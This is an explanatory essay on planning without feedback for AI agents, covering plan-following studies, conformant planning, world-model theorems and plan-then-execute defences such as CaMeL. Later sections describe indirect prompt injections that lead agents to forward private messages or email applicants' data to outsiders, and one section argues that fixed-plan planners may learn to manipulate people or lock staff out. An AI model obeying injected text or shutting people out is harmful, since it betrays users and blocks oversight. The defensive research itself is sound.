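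Capable executors also depart from what they are told. Agre and Chapman recorded pairs of people playing cooperative video games. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually didn't turn immediately. There might be no opening on the left yet, so turning at once would mean walking into a wall, or there might be a monster on the right to shoot first. If only a right turn made sense, a player might assume that her partner had mixed up the words and turn right without comment. The players treated these responses as following the instruction.

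Suchman (1985) goes further in *Plans and Situated Actions*, arguing that plans are "inherently vague" and that whoever follows an instruction has to work out what it means in the circumstances. She was an anthropologist at Xerox studying a photocopier whose help system tried to guide people by recognising their plans. In an exercise she describes, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked students to write down a short conversation and, beside it, what the speakers had understood. The task grew as he demanded more precision, because each explanation introduced further things to explain, and the students eventually gave up. If this is true of instructions in general, no amount of detail can remove the executor's discretion.

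This is a good reason to expect people to use discretion when they carry out plans written in ordinary language, but it's less convincing for a computer. The software defines what `pg_restore` does, and the scheduler runs the command regardless of why the data is needed. So even when both have the same plan, Suchman's claim that plans don't determine the actual course of action is false of the scheduler, though probably true of the administrator.

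### Whether language models follow their own plans

A language model can treat a plan as strict instructions or as loose advice. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which programming agents worked with different plans or none. A standard plan helped the agents fix more bugs, and periodic reminders reduced violations of the plan. The agents did worse with a poor plan than with none. The plans evidently influenced the agents, even though the agents didn't always follow them.

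Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested what happens when a program enforces the plan. In September 2026, they reported on three models and four sets of tasks: household games in ALFWorld, two collections of web tasks, and software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. A model could declare any of four planning modes:

- *Predefined*: write a fixed plan and follow it without replanning.
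- *Sequential*: carry out one step at a time and revise the rest when necessary.
- *Hierarchical*: divide the task into subgoals and give them to separate workers.
- *Search*: write several competing plans, try each from a fresh start, and let a judge choose the best attempt.

The model was tested under three conditions. In the first, it worked in a plain agent loop with no declared plan. In the second, it declared a mode and wrote a plan, which went into the prompt of the same loop, but nothing made the model follow it. In the third, the enforced condition, a separate program for each mode controlled the order of the work.

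Without enforcement, the models often failed to carry out their declared steps in order. On the household games, the software bugs and the web collection Mind2Web, 12% to 45% of runs matched their plans, depending on the model and the tasks. On WebArena, the other web collection, 42% to 68% did. The models followed longer plans less often. In the household games, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

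These rates are rough. A program counted a run as a match if it found an action for every usable step in the declared order, with extra actions allowed. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed only 71% of the time (κ = 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the program agreed with them about as weakly. A mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, since skipping a pointless step is a good use of the model's discretion.

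These are the success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For the enforced rows, Oota and colleagues made the model use the same mode on every task.

| Condition | Household games | WebArena | Software bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No declared plan | 44.0% | 45.5% | 38.4% |
| Plan in the prompt, not enforced | 48.0% | 47.2% | 36.0% |
| Predefined, enforced | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Sequential, enforced | 63.3% | 38.9% | 39.5% |
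| Hierarchical, enforced | 84.0% | 53.7% | 44.2% |
| Search, enforced | 91.8% | 58.0% | 40.0% |

The rise from 48% to 92% on the household games is little evidence about fixed plans, because it came from search, which made about three attempts per task. Extra attempts don't explain all of the gain, since three runs of the plain loop with the same judge reached only 52.6%. But search requires resetting the environment after each attempt, and a company can't do that with a live database that has already taken new orders.

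Enforcing a fixed plan had a smaller effect. Compared with leaving the plan unenforced, it raised the success rate in nine of the 12 combinations of model and tasks, made no difference in one and lowered the rate in two. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement, because models in the unenforced condition chose their own modes and often chose sequential plans. Still, the results suggest that the freedom to depart from its plan often helps a model little.

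Even the enforced fixed plans left some discretion. The instructions let the executor use the result of an action to finish the current step, but not to change later steps. A run from the unenforced condition illustrates this kind of discretion. The plan was to go to the countertop and take a mug, without specifying which countertop. The model went to one countertop, then took a mug from another, and the run still matched its plan perfectly.

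### Why the planner can't control every step

Removing this discretion by writing a more detailed plan is often impractical when the executor is a language-model agent. Daneshi, Patra and colleagues explain why in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, a workshop paper for the 2026 ICAPS planning conference. In their example, a conventional planner produces a travel plan with steps such as booking a flight, and an agent carries out each booking.

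Planning a flight booking in full detail is difficult, partly because the agent is unpredictable and may make mistakes. The planner would also need to list every airline, departure time and layover, which could make its search unmanageable. It may not even know the options beforehand, because the agent has to query a booking service to find out which flights exist. The agent therefore has to start the step before anyone can settle the details.

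The best choice within a step can also depend on later steps. A robot's grip on an object, for example, affects what it can do with the object afterwards. Daneshi and colleagues deal with this by telling the booking agent how its step connects to the rest of the plan. They also give it the trip's budget, which the planner's model doesn't include, so the agent can book a cheaper hotel if the planned one costs too much.

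This flexibility can invalidate the rest of the plan. If the agent books a different hotel, a later step may send the taxi to the wrong place. The demonstration system handles such a mismatch by keeping the new booking, updating the planner's model and replanning the remaining steps. If two bookings have incompatible times, it discards the latest one and replans. The paper shows that such a system can be built, but gives no success rates. It also shows that when the executor makes choices the planner didn't predict, the planner needs feedback about them.

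### Where open-loop execution stops

Agre and Chapman's program Pengi suggests a way to tell at what level of detail a plan is open-loop, which is to check whether each action is triggered by its place in the plan or by what the executor perceives. Pengi plays a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. When no cube is in line with the bee, the penguin may have to kick a cube so that it stops against another one, walk around it, and kick it again. A planner could write this as four steps. A simple executor would make the final kick because its program counter, which records its place in the plan, had reached four. Pengi has no plan and makes the same kick because it detects that the cube is likely to hit the bee.

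Execution is open-loop when the executor takes each action because it comes next in the plan, rather than because of what it expects the action to achieve. A plan is therefore open-loop only down to the level of detail at which the executor starts choosing actions by their expected consequences, and each step may contain an agent below that level.

An experimenter can look for that level by applying Kenton and colleagues' causal test to a single step. Suppose one step is to free 50 gigabytes on the new disk, and someone has moved the invoices into the temporary folder. A script that always empties this folder will delete the invoices. An executor that learns about the move and clears other files instead is choosing its actions by their consequences.

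Reacting to an observation isn't enough to pass this test. A program that resends lost data during a copy has a feedback loop, but its response is fixed. The software that compares the two databases is a harder case, because it may estimate how long several methods would take and pick the fastest. It chooses by consequences, but an administrator can usually ignore the choice because all the methods should give the same answer, which isn't true of a choice between deleting temporary files and deleting invoices.

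If the company writes the seven steps as goals and gives them to a language model one at a time, the sequence can be open-loop even though the model runs an agent loop within each step. The administrator settles the order of the work by approving the list, but the model decides what to delete if the disk fills on Saturday.

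## Whether planning without feedback demands deeper models

If the scheduler makes no decisions on Saturday, the planner has to prepare on Friday for everything that could go wrong. A planner that can't observe the world again after it starts may need to know more about it beforehand, and some of that knowledge could make the planner more dangerous. This may be awkward for people who prefer fixed plans because they seem safer.

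### The argument

1. A planner that can't correct errors during execution has to foresee them.
2. In tasks that involve people, many errors depend on what people do, so the planner has to foresee people.
3. Training a planner to succeed without replanning therefore favours good predictions of people.
4. A system that predicts people well is better placed to deceive or manipulate them, so forbidding replanning may produce a more dangerous planner.

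Heating a house shows why someone might believe that planning without feedback demands deeper models. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without any information about the weather. A timetable written in advance, which switches the heater on and off at set times, depends on a weather forecast and, if anyone is at home, on a guess about when they will open the windows.

Parts of the argument appear in Ngo and Yudkowsky's 2021 conversations, though they didn't connect them to replanning. Yudkowsky thought it would be lethally dangerous to have an AI design nanomachines, and even more dangerous to have it "model human psychology in tremendous detail". He expected any working alignment method to consist mostly of keeping the system from thinking about subjects it didn't strictly need. If fixed plans require a model of the people involved, they make it harder to restrict the system's thinking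 in this way.

Ngo suggested measuring the pressure by asking how much extra reward a system that designs nanomachines would get from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at engineering. Yudkowsky answered that abilities can also arise where nothing rewards them. Natural selection rewarded humans for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the ability to build nuclear power plants came along with that, though it was never rewarded itself. Ngo's question is still worth asking about fixed plans, because removing feedback could raise the reward for modelling humans.

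### Searching over sets of states

In AI, *conformant planning* is the search for a single list of actions that works from every possible starting state. The definition in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* (Haslum and Jonsson, 1999) also requires the plan to work however its uncertain actions turn out.

Goldberg's *Orienting Polygonal Parts without Sensors* gives the example of a robot that could be anywhere in a square room. It can reach the northwest corner by driving north until a wall stops it and then driving west. A planner could find this plan by tracking the robot's possible positions. Suppose the room is divided into nine cells, three by three, and a robot that drives into a wall stays where it is. At first, the robot could be in any of the nine cells. One move north leaves six possibilities, because the robot can't still be in the southernmost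 row. A second move north leaves three, and two moves west leave two and then one. The planner can therefore determine the robot's exact final position without any observations.

In general, let B be the set of states that are possible before action a. The set afterwards is

S(a, B) = {s′ : s′ can follow from taking a in some state s in B}.

A plan works if every possible state after its last action is a goal state. Finding one is ordinary search, but over sets of states instead of single states. There are far more sets than states. The nine cells form 511 non-empty sets, and n yes/no facts give 2ⁿ states but 2^(2ⁿ) sets, so five facts give 32 states and more than four billion sets.

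### What the complexity results measure

Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, compares how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists that is certain to reach the goal:

| Planning problem | What the executor observes | Form of the plan | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical: known start, predictable actions | Nothing, and it doesn't need to | List | PSPACE-complete |
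| Contingent, with full observation | Everything | Branching | EXP-complete |
| Conformant | Nothing | List | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Contingent, with partial observation | Some facts | Branching | 2-EXP-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the problem's description. EXP allows exponential time, EXPSPACE exponential memory, and 2-EXP doubly exponential time. Each class contains the ones before it, and a class's complete problems are its hardest. Haslum and Jonsson proved the result for conformant planning, and Rintanen the one for partial observation.

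Planning with no observations is harder than planning with perfect observations, but planning with partial observations is harder than either, because the planner has to both reason about sets of states and write branches. A few sensors still do no harm, since a plan can ignore them, and an agent that replans never has to write out all the branches.

If the plan only has to succeed with some minimum probability, such as 90%, no algorithm can decide in general whether a suitable fixed plan exists. Rintanen credits this result to Madani, Hanks and Condon. The search for a plan has no safe stopping point, because longer plans may keep raising the chance of success.

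None of this shows that a conformant planner needs a richer model. In Rintanen's definition, a planning problem has five parts: the facts that describe the world, the possible starting states, the available actions, the goal, and the facts the executor can observe. To go from full observation to none, Rintanen changes only the last part. The planner gets the same model of the world but, in the worst case, has to search much longer.

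Many problems are also easier than the worst case. Haslum and Jonsson show that polynomial memory is enough if the plan has to be reasonably short. It is also enough if each action has the same effect in every state, no matter how little the planner knows about the starting state. In practice, more search can sometimes substitute for feedback, as it did in the block-pushing experiments.

These results leave out an important question, which is where the model comes from. The conformant planners in these papers are given a correct description of the world. A planner with less information would have to start from a larger set B or allow for more possible results of each action. It might then find no plan, which would give it a reason to learn more.

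A planner without feedback can sometimes plan around people without modeling their psychology or predicting what they will do. Haslum and Jonsson mention games as a case where other agents act independently of the planner. A conformant planner allows for every move those agents could make, without estimating how likely each one is. It therefore needs information about what people *could* do, which is usually much easier to find out than what they *will* do.

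### What the world-model theorems cover

Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind show that sufficiently capable agents must have learned how their environment works, which seems at first to support the argument.

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that makes one decision in an environment of causally linked variables. Something changes one or more of these variables, the agent is told what changed, and it has to decide well without retraining. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She has to judge each patient's risk without first experimenting on them.

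Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of this kind, if the agent decides optimally after every change in a very large family of changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causes and probabilities of everything that influences its success. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is slightly inaccurate.

Like a planner that writes a fixed plan, this agent gets no feedback after it decides. But the theorem assumes that the decision doesn't alter the environment on which success depends. A doctor's risk estimate fits that assumption, but a script that moves a database doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to decisions that do alter the environment, but they don't prove it. The theorem also applies only to agents that can handle a huge range of changes, and a planner can write a good script for one weekend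 without that ability.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider long sequences of actions that do change the environment. They assume that:

- the environment has finitely many states, and the agent always observes the current one;
- the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s stay the same over time;
- every state can be reached from every other;
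- the agent follows a deterministic policy that chooses actions from its goal and the history so far.

The agent receives goals with up to n stages, such as reaching one state and then another. On each goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. Someone who only watches which actions it chooses can then estimate every transition probability P, with an error of at most

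√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.11 when n = 51 and about 0.03 when n = 501.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a button sometimes opens a door. The agent has to press it ten times, and its first action commits it to betting either that the door will open at most k times or that it will open more than k times. If the agent bets on "more than k" when k is 2 but "at most k" when k is 3, the door probably opens about 30% of the time. An agent that chooses well for many such bets must have this information somewhere in its policy, although Richens and colleagues don't claim that it uses the information to plan. But they also prove that an agent that cares only about the next state can act optimally without a model.

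A planner without feedback will usually fall outside this theorem because it can't perform well enough. For example, an agent following the best policy can read the lock's random code from the sign, but a planner that has to fix every action in advance can only guess it.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this obstacle by comparing the agent with the best policy that has the same observations. The theorem then holds for δ below one half even if all states look identical, so it covers planners that never receive feedback.

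Cifuentes calls this "somewhat counterintuitive", but the explanation makes it less impressive. The goals in the proof have no deadline, so the agent needs skill only to choose its bet. After that it can wander at random and still do as well as possible, and it may win without ever finding out. If the goals referred only to things the agent could observe, an agent that observed nothing would need no model at all. Cifuentes suspects that a penalty for taking too long could make the theorem false.

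In both the 2025 theorem and Cifuentes's extension, the agent needs a model because it can achieve so many different goals. An equally general agent with feedback already needs accurate transition probabilities, including probabilities about any people in its environment. Taking away its feedback adds nothing to what the theorems require, so they give the deeper-modelling argument little support when the planner is general-purpose.

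The argument is more convincing for narrow tasks such as heating a house, where a simple device can rely on feedback instead of a model. Richens and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that the world is its own best model. A planner that writes a fixed timetable can't observe the world once execution begins.

### Actions that make uncertainty irrelevant

Some fixed plans work without better predictions because their actions lead to the same result from many starting points. The robot in the square room and machines that handle parts in factories both rely on this.

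Goldberg's paper explains how a gripper with two parallel jaws can line up a rectangular part that lies at an unknown angle. When the jaws close, the part rotates until two of its sides lie flat against them. If the part is twice as long as it is wide, the long sides end up flat whenever they start within about 63 degrees of the jaws. Otherwise the short sides do. The gripper then opens, turns 45 degrees and squeezes again. Whichever sides were flat before, the long sides are now 45 degrees from the jaws, so the second squeeze leaves them flat. The part's angle is then known, except that the part may be rotated by 180 degrees.

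Goldberg proves that a suitable sequence exists for any part with a polygonal outline, up to this kind of symmetry, and gives an algorithm that finds the shortest one. The planner needs to know the part's shape, but not how it landed. Among other simplifications, it assumes that the jaws are frictionless and touch the part at the same moment. Goldberg admits that the contacts are almost never exactly simultaneous, and extends the method to cases where one jaw touches first. This fits a remark in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) that a model only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

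Erdmann and Mason (1988), in *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, had earlier done something similar with a tray, using a simple model of sliding to plan a series of tilts that would leave an object in a known orientation. They ran the programs on a tray attached to a robot arm and report that "sometimes the programs work". They point out that the program doesn't need a sensor or a branch, because the mechanics of the tray make the object slide or stay put depending on where it is, as a conditional plan would. LaValle (2020), in *Gaining Information Without Sensors*, describes a tray with barriers in which six tilts bring a ball to the same corner from any starting position.

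Tray tilting belongs to an approach called minimalism, which *Sensorless Pose Determination using Randomized Action Sequences* (2018) describes as "the art of doing X without Y". In the thesis *Model-free Sensorless Manipulation*, a long enough sequence of random actions sometimes brought an object to a predictable final position, both in simulations and on real robots, without sensors, a model or any information about the object's properties. So success without feedback doesn't always require deeper prediction, and occasionally requires no prediction.

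Goldberg also notes that some problems have no guaranteed plan. But computers offer many actions that make missing information irrelevant. In the database move, the script could begin by closing every other connection to the old database and blocking new ones. The planner then wouldn't need to find out about the forgotten reporting job, because the job could no longer add rows.

This solution is less attractive when the uncertainty comes from people. An action that makes their behaviour irrelevant usually works by restricting them. Blocking every connection also shuts out an employee who logs in on Saturday for a good reason, perhaps to stop the move. A planner rewarded for fixed plans that nobody can disrupt might learn to lock people out rather than predict them. Locking them out could be the bigger safety problem, because it takes much less intelligence than predicting them.

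### Alternatives to deeper prediction

A planner that isn't allowed to replan can deal with the reporting job in at least four ways:

| Response | What it does about the reporting job | What it has to know | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict more | Infers that such a job probably exists and when it runs | How the company and its staff work | Requires the knowledge that the argument warns about |
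| Choose robust actions | Blocks all other connections | What could interfere | May shut people out |
| Ask before starting | Requests a list of programs that write to the database | Which facts matter | Can't reveal what hasn't happened yet |
| Refuse | Reports that it can't write a reliable script | The limits of its own knowledge | Leaves the job undone |

Asking seems the best first choice for most tasks. A log of last week's connections would probably show the reporting job, and reading it takes no insight into anyone's character. This information is also feedback, but it arrives before the plan is finished, so the execution can still be open-loop.

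Engineers have long made the same trade in factories. Goldberg describes vibratory bowl feeders, which shake parts up a spiral track. Parts in the wrong orientation fall back into the bowl and start up the track again. The feeder needs no sensors, but specialists design the track by trial and error, and adapting a feeder to a new part can take months.

Asking questions before acting works less well when the outcome depends on decisions that people haven't made yet. Suppose a planner has to write ten emails to a supplier in advance, without reading any replies. It can find out little beforehand, and no polite wording will work regardless of what the supplier replies. It can either predict the supplier's behavior or refuse the task. If its training rewards only completed deals, refusing earns no reward, so the training pushes it to model people. Developers could reduce this pressure by keeping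 the penalty for asking questions low and giving some credit for a justified refusal.

The argument is also weaker for language models, because they learn a great deal about people from human writing before anyone decides whether they may replan. Forbidding replanning in use doesn't change what they have learned. The restriction could still matter if developers trained the model further on fixed plans or chose a more capable model to make up for the lost feedback. Choosing a more capable model seems more likely, since it takes no new training.

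An experiment could test whether planning without feedback changes what a planner learns. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with replanning and one with fixed plans only, until both succeeded equally often. They would then measure how well each copy predicts people's behavior in unfamiliar situations. The robot experiments on replanning can't settle this question, because most changed how often a trained planner ran, not what it had learned.

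If the deeper-modelling argument is right, the copy trained on fixed plans should predict people better, at least when its training tasks involved people. The researchers could then add robust actions to the tasks, or let the planner ask questions before it starts. If the difference disappeared, the pressure to model people would come from lacking these options, and developers could reduce it without allowing replanning. In small simulated worlds, the researchers could measure each copy's knowledge directly with the method of Richens and colleagues. That method recovered fairly accurate transition probabilities from agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

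Training both copies on tasks that involve no people would test Yudkowsky's reply to Ngo. If they still became much better at predicting people, that ability would be a by-product of learning to plan, and whether they were allowed to replan would make little difference to it.

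## Plan-then-execute designs for language-model agents

Planning without feedback usually makes it harder to recover from mistakes, but builders of language-model agents sometimes accept this because feedback can be dangerous. An agent that reads emails, web pages or database records during a job may mistake their text for instructions. For example, a stranger might send an email that tells the recipient's AI assistant to forward private messages, and the assistant might obey. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection. In a plan-then-execute design, a model chooses the steps before it reads any such text, so hidden instructions can't replace those steps.

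### The ReAct pattern

The usual alternative is ReAct (short for "reason" and "act"), one of the most common agent-loop designs. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) let a model output either an action that the environment accepts or any text, which they call a "thought". Each action returns an observation. A thought doesn't change the environment, but it stays in the model's context and can influence later choices. In one household game, a model without thoughts kept acting as if a pepper shaker were in a sink, even though an earlier observation had shown that it wasn't there. AutoGPT uses a version of this pattern, with written reasoning and a single command in each call.

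The early results were mixed. Google's PaLM-540B judged 60.9% of factual claims correctly using ReAct with access to Wikipedia, compared with 56.3% using reasoning alone. On questions that required combining several articles, it scored slightly lower with ReAct, at 27.4% compared with 29.4%. In a sample of failures, Yao and colleagues found invented facts in 56% of the reasoning-only cases and in none of ReAct's. Bad reasoning, which included repeating the same thoughts and actions, accounted for a larger share of ReAct's failures than of the reasoning-only ones, and 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful.

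*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later argued that success in the household games depended mainly on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, not on alternating thoughts with actions. This is a good reason to doubt the value of the written thoughts, but it doesn't show that the observations were useless.

The observations also cause the security problem. Each one enters the same context as the user's request, and the model chooses its next action based on the whole context. No known method reliably makes a model follow instructions in one part of its context while treating another part purely as data.

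### Choosing the steps first

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes six designs based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The strictest design gives the model no feedback from its actions. A shop's chatbot, for instance, might only be able to choose between sending the customer a link to their last order and a link to the password page.

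Plan-then-execute is more permissive. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The model plans one call to read today's calendar and another to send an email to the boss's address, with the body left blank. The executor fills in the body with the result of the first call. Someone who hides instructions in a calendar entry can change what the boss reads, but can't add a third call. Security engineers call this protection control-flow integrity.

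The sequence of calls is open-loop because nothing in the calendar affects which call comes next. But the contents of the email depend on what the assistant finds in the calendar, so an attacker could still influence them even if the planner settles every step in advance.

Builders also choose these designs for cost and predictability. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, note that a ReAct agent calls its model once per action. A plan-then-execute system can call an expensive model once and leave the steps to a cheaper model or ordinary code. It can also run independent steps at the same time, and they report that this has made some tasks up to 3.6 times faster. However, the user has to wait for the whole plan before any step runs. Writing the plan can take 3,000 to 4,500 tokens, which may be more than a ReAct agent would need for a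 whole simple task.

### One email from request to result

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, replaces the list of calls with a program. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a task in which a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. A planner, which CaMeL calls the privileged model, turns the request into something like this:

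```
message = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_email(to=address, subject="Meeting tomorrow", body="...")
```

The work then proceeds as follows:

1. The planner writes the program from the request and a description of the available tools. It hasn't seen the email and never will.
2. An interpreter runs the first line and stores the email in a variable.
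3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools, and the interpreter accepts its answer only in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from, so it marks the address as derived from an untrusted email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for that tool. Reading the latest email is always allowed, but sending requires a trusted recipient. If Bob's address is on the user's list, the email goes out, and otherwise the assistant can ask the user to approve it.
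6. Bob receives a reminder whose subject and text the planner wrote.

If the latest email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox, the instruction fails because the program has no line that forwards anything and the only model that reads the instruction has no tools. The hidden text might still cause the quarantined model to return a stranger's address instead of Bob's. The permission check is there to guard against this. Willison's 2023 design had the two models but not the check. The DeepMind researchers showed that an attacker could exploit this if the assistant was sending a confidential document to an address it had found in meeting notes.

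The protection partly depends on the user. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and a user who gets too many approval requests may start accepting them all. Willison was nevertheless enthusiastic, because most other defences use a model to detect attacks, and an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets past the detector.

### What a fixed sequence leaves exposed

The most obvious gap in plan-then-execute designs is that they don't protect the content passed between steps. If a plan is to find a company's latest report, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive, whoever controls the web page hosting the report can influence what she reads, even if the executor follows the plan perfectly.

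A plan also gives little protection if its steps are too general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Hidden text could still get it to move sensitive files to a public folder. The design also doesn't help if the user pastes an attacker's text into the request, because the planner treats the request as trusted.

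Systems made of several agents have a less obvious gap. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated it with three agents that each ran CaMeL. The user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The coordinator put the summary into its instruction to the third agent, whose planner trusted the whole instruction. When the database contained a hidden request, that planner added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

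Each agent wrote its plan before running it. But the third agent's planner started after the first agent had read the database, so the system as a whole contained a call-back step that gave new text to a planner. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. Instructions may not depend on anything a tool has returned, and the receiving agent's planner never sees the data.

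### From a for-loop to a full agent

Del Rosario and colleagues describe plan-then-execute as a family of designs that differ mainly in how intelligent the executor is. The simplest executor is a for-loop that calls a predefined function for each step of the plan. A more capable one uses a small model to work out which tool and arguments a step needs. The most capable is a ReAct agent that receives one step as its goal.

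With a ReAct executor, untrusted text can't change the order of the steps, but it can redirect the agent within a step. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the executor only the tool that the current step requires. An executor adding up a bill, for example, would have a calculator but no access to email. CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, supports this by letting each task have its own list of tools, which overrides the agent's list. This restriction protects a step that needs only a calculator much better than one that has to read a stranger's message and reply to it.

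They also consider a fixed plan brittle. They suggest adding branches, or calling a replanner after each step with the objective, the original plan and the results so far. Either is easy to add with LangGraph, a library for building agents as graphs of connected steps.

A replanner that reads the results also reads whatever an attacker has put in them. Replanning of this kind therefore gives up much of the security that came from planning first, although the guide recommends both. The name "plan-then-execute" doesn't tell a buyer which version she is getting:

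| Design | What the planner settles in advance | Loop | What untrusted text can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, run by a for-loop | Every call and its order | Open, except for contents passed along | Contents passed between steps |
| Program with branches | Every call that could run | Closed | Contents, and which branch runs |
| Fixed list, with a ReAct agent for each step | The order of the steps | Open between steps, closed within them | Anything the step's tools allow |
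| Plan with replanning | The first version of the plan | Closed | All later steps, if the planner reads the results |
| ReAct | Nothing | Closed | The next action |

### Plan modes in coding agents

In coding agents, the word "plan" has a weaker sense. In the plan mode that Anthropic added to its coding agent Claude Code in 2025, the model explores a project without editing it, writes a plan and waits for approval. Once the user approves, an ordinary agent loop does the work with the plan in its context. The program doesn't compare later edits with the plan, so the approved plan doesn't bind the agent. The permission settings limit the agent's actions and can require the user to confirm individual edits and commands.

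Plan mode also reverses the order that protects CaMeL. The model reads the project's files before it writes the plan, so text hidden in those files can influence the plan. This order makes sense for programming, because a model can hardly decide what to change before it has read the code. Plan mode also lets the user correct a misunderstanding early, which is useful even though models often depart from unenforced plans.

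The designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose for their example coding agent do not include plan-then-execute. In the safest one, a quarantined model reads outside documentation and converts it into a strictly formatted list of functions, whose names might be limited to 30 characters. The main agent sees only this list. It can still revise its work after every step, but it loses the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on.

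### What the protection costs

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, Slack and travel accounts, where some of the data contains hidden instructions from attackers. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give CaMeL's original completion rate as 67%, but later tests by other groups found lower rates. In *Kairos* (2026), one model completed 87.0% of the tasks without any defence and 40.4% with CaMeL and its permission checks, while the share of successful attacks fell from 28.3% to 0.4%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for a rival defence that keeps the agent loop.

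Some of these losses come from permission checks rather than from fixing the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its permission checks on, and attributes the low rate to checks strict enough to make many tasks impossible. A similar system, TypeGuard, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without such checks and 8 with them.

Peters-Gill and colleagues left the permission checks off, so their results give a better idea of how much the fixed plan reduces performance. They used 112 tasks about managing industrial equipment, which a coordinating agent distributed among four specialists. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before it saw any data. Sometimes a specialist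 couldn't find readings for the requested dates and returned readings for nearby dates, and the program continued as normal. The planner also needed a description of every tool's output format because it had to write code to process results it hadn't seen, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the results directly.

CaMeL's benefit depended heavily on the model. In a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks against GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time without CaMeL and 0.5% of the time with it. Without CaMeL, 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5, and none of 949 succeeded against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune, since attackers who adapt to a particular model have had some success against every frontier model in a large public competition. For the strongest models, CaMeL's guarantee against attacks nobody has thought of yet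 is therefore a stronger reason to use it than the attacks it stopped in these tests.

CaMeL is also expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured its token use with GPT-4o and found that the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence. Planning once doesn't lower the total cost if the rest of the system uses up the savings.

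### Tasks that can't be planned from the request

AgentDojo probably overstates how well fixed plans work. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it sees while carrying it out. An agent asked to pay a bill, for example, can tell from the request that it should read the bill and then send the money. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that can't be fully planned from the request. A shopping site might ask the agent to log in before paying, and then email it a one-time code that it has to look up.

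CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3%. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that means little because it completed no tasks. DRIFT also starts from a plan, but it has a validator that can allow departures from the plan. With GPT-4o, DRIFT completed 30.0% of the tasks and reduced the share of successful attacks from 37.8% to 0.8%.

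A planner that expects a login page can write a branch for it, so CaMeL's score of zero doesn't rule out handling one with a plan written in advance. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried this approach in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner writes the entire program before the system observes the screen. When the program runs, it uses a vision model to identify what is visible, compares the result with a prediction (such as whether there is a cookie banner) and takes the matching branch.

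These programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches for the programs CaMeL writes for AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan never ran, but the branches helped. The system completed 35 of 60 tasks in at least one of three attempts when the planner was told to observe and verify before acting, and 11 without those instructions.

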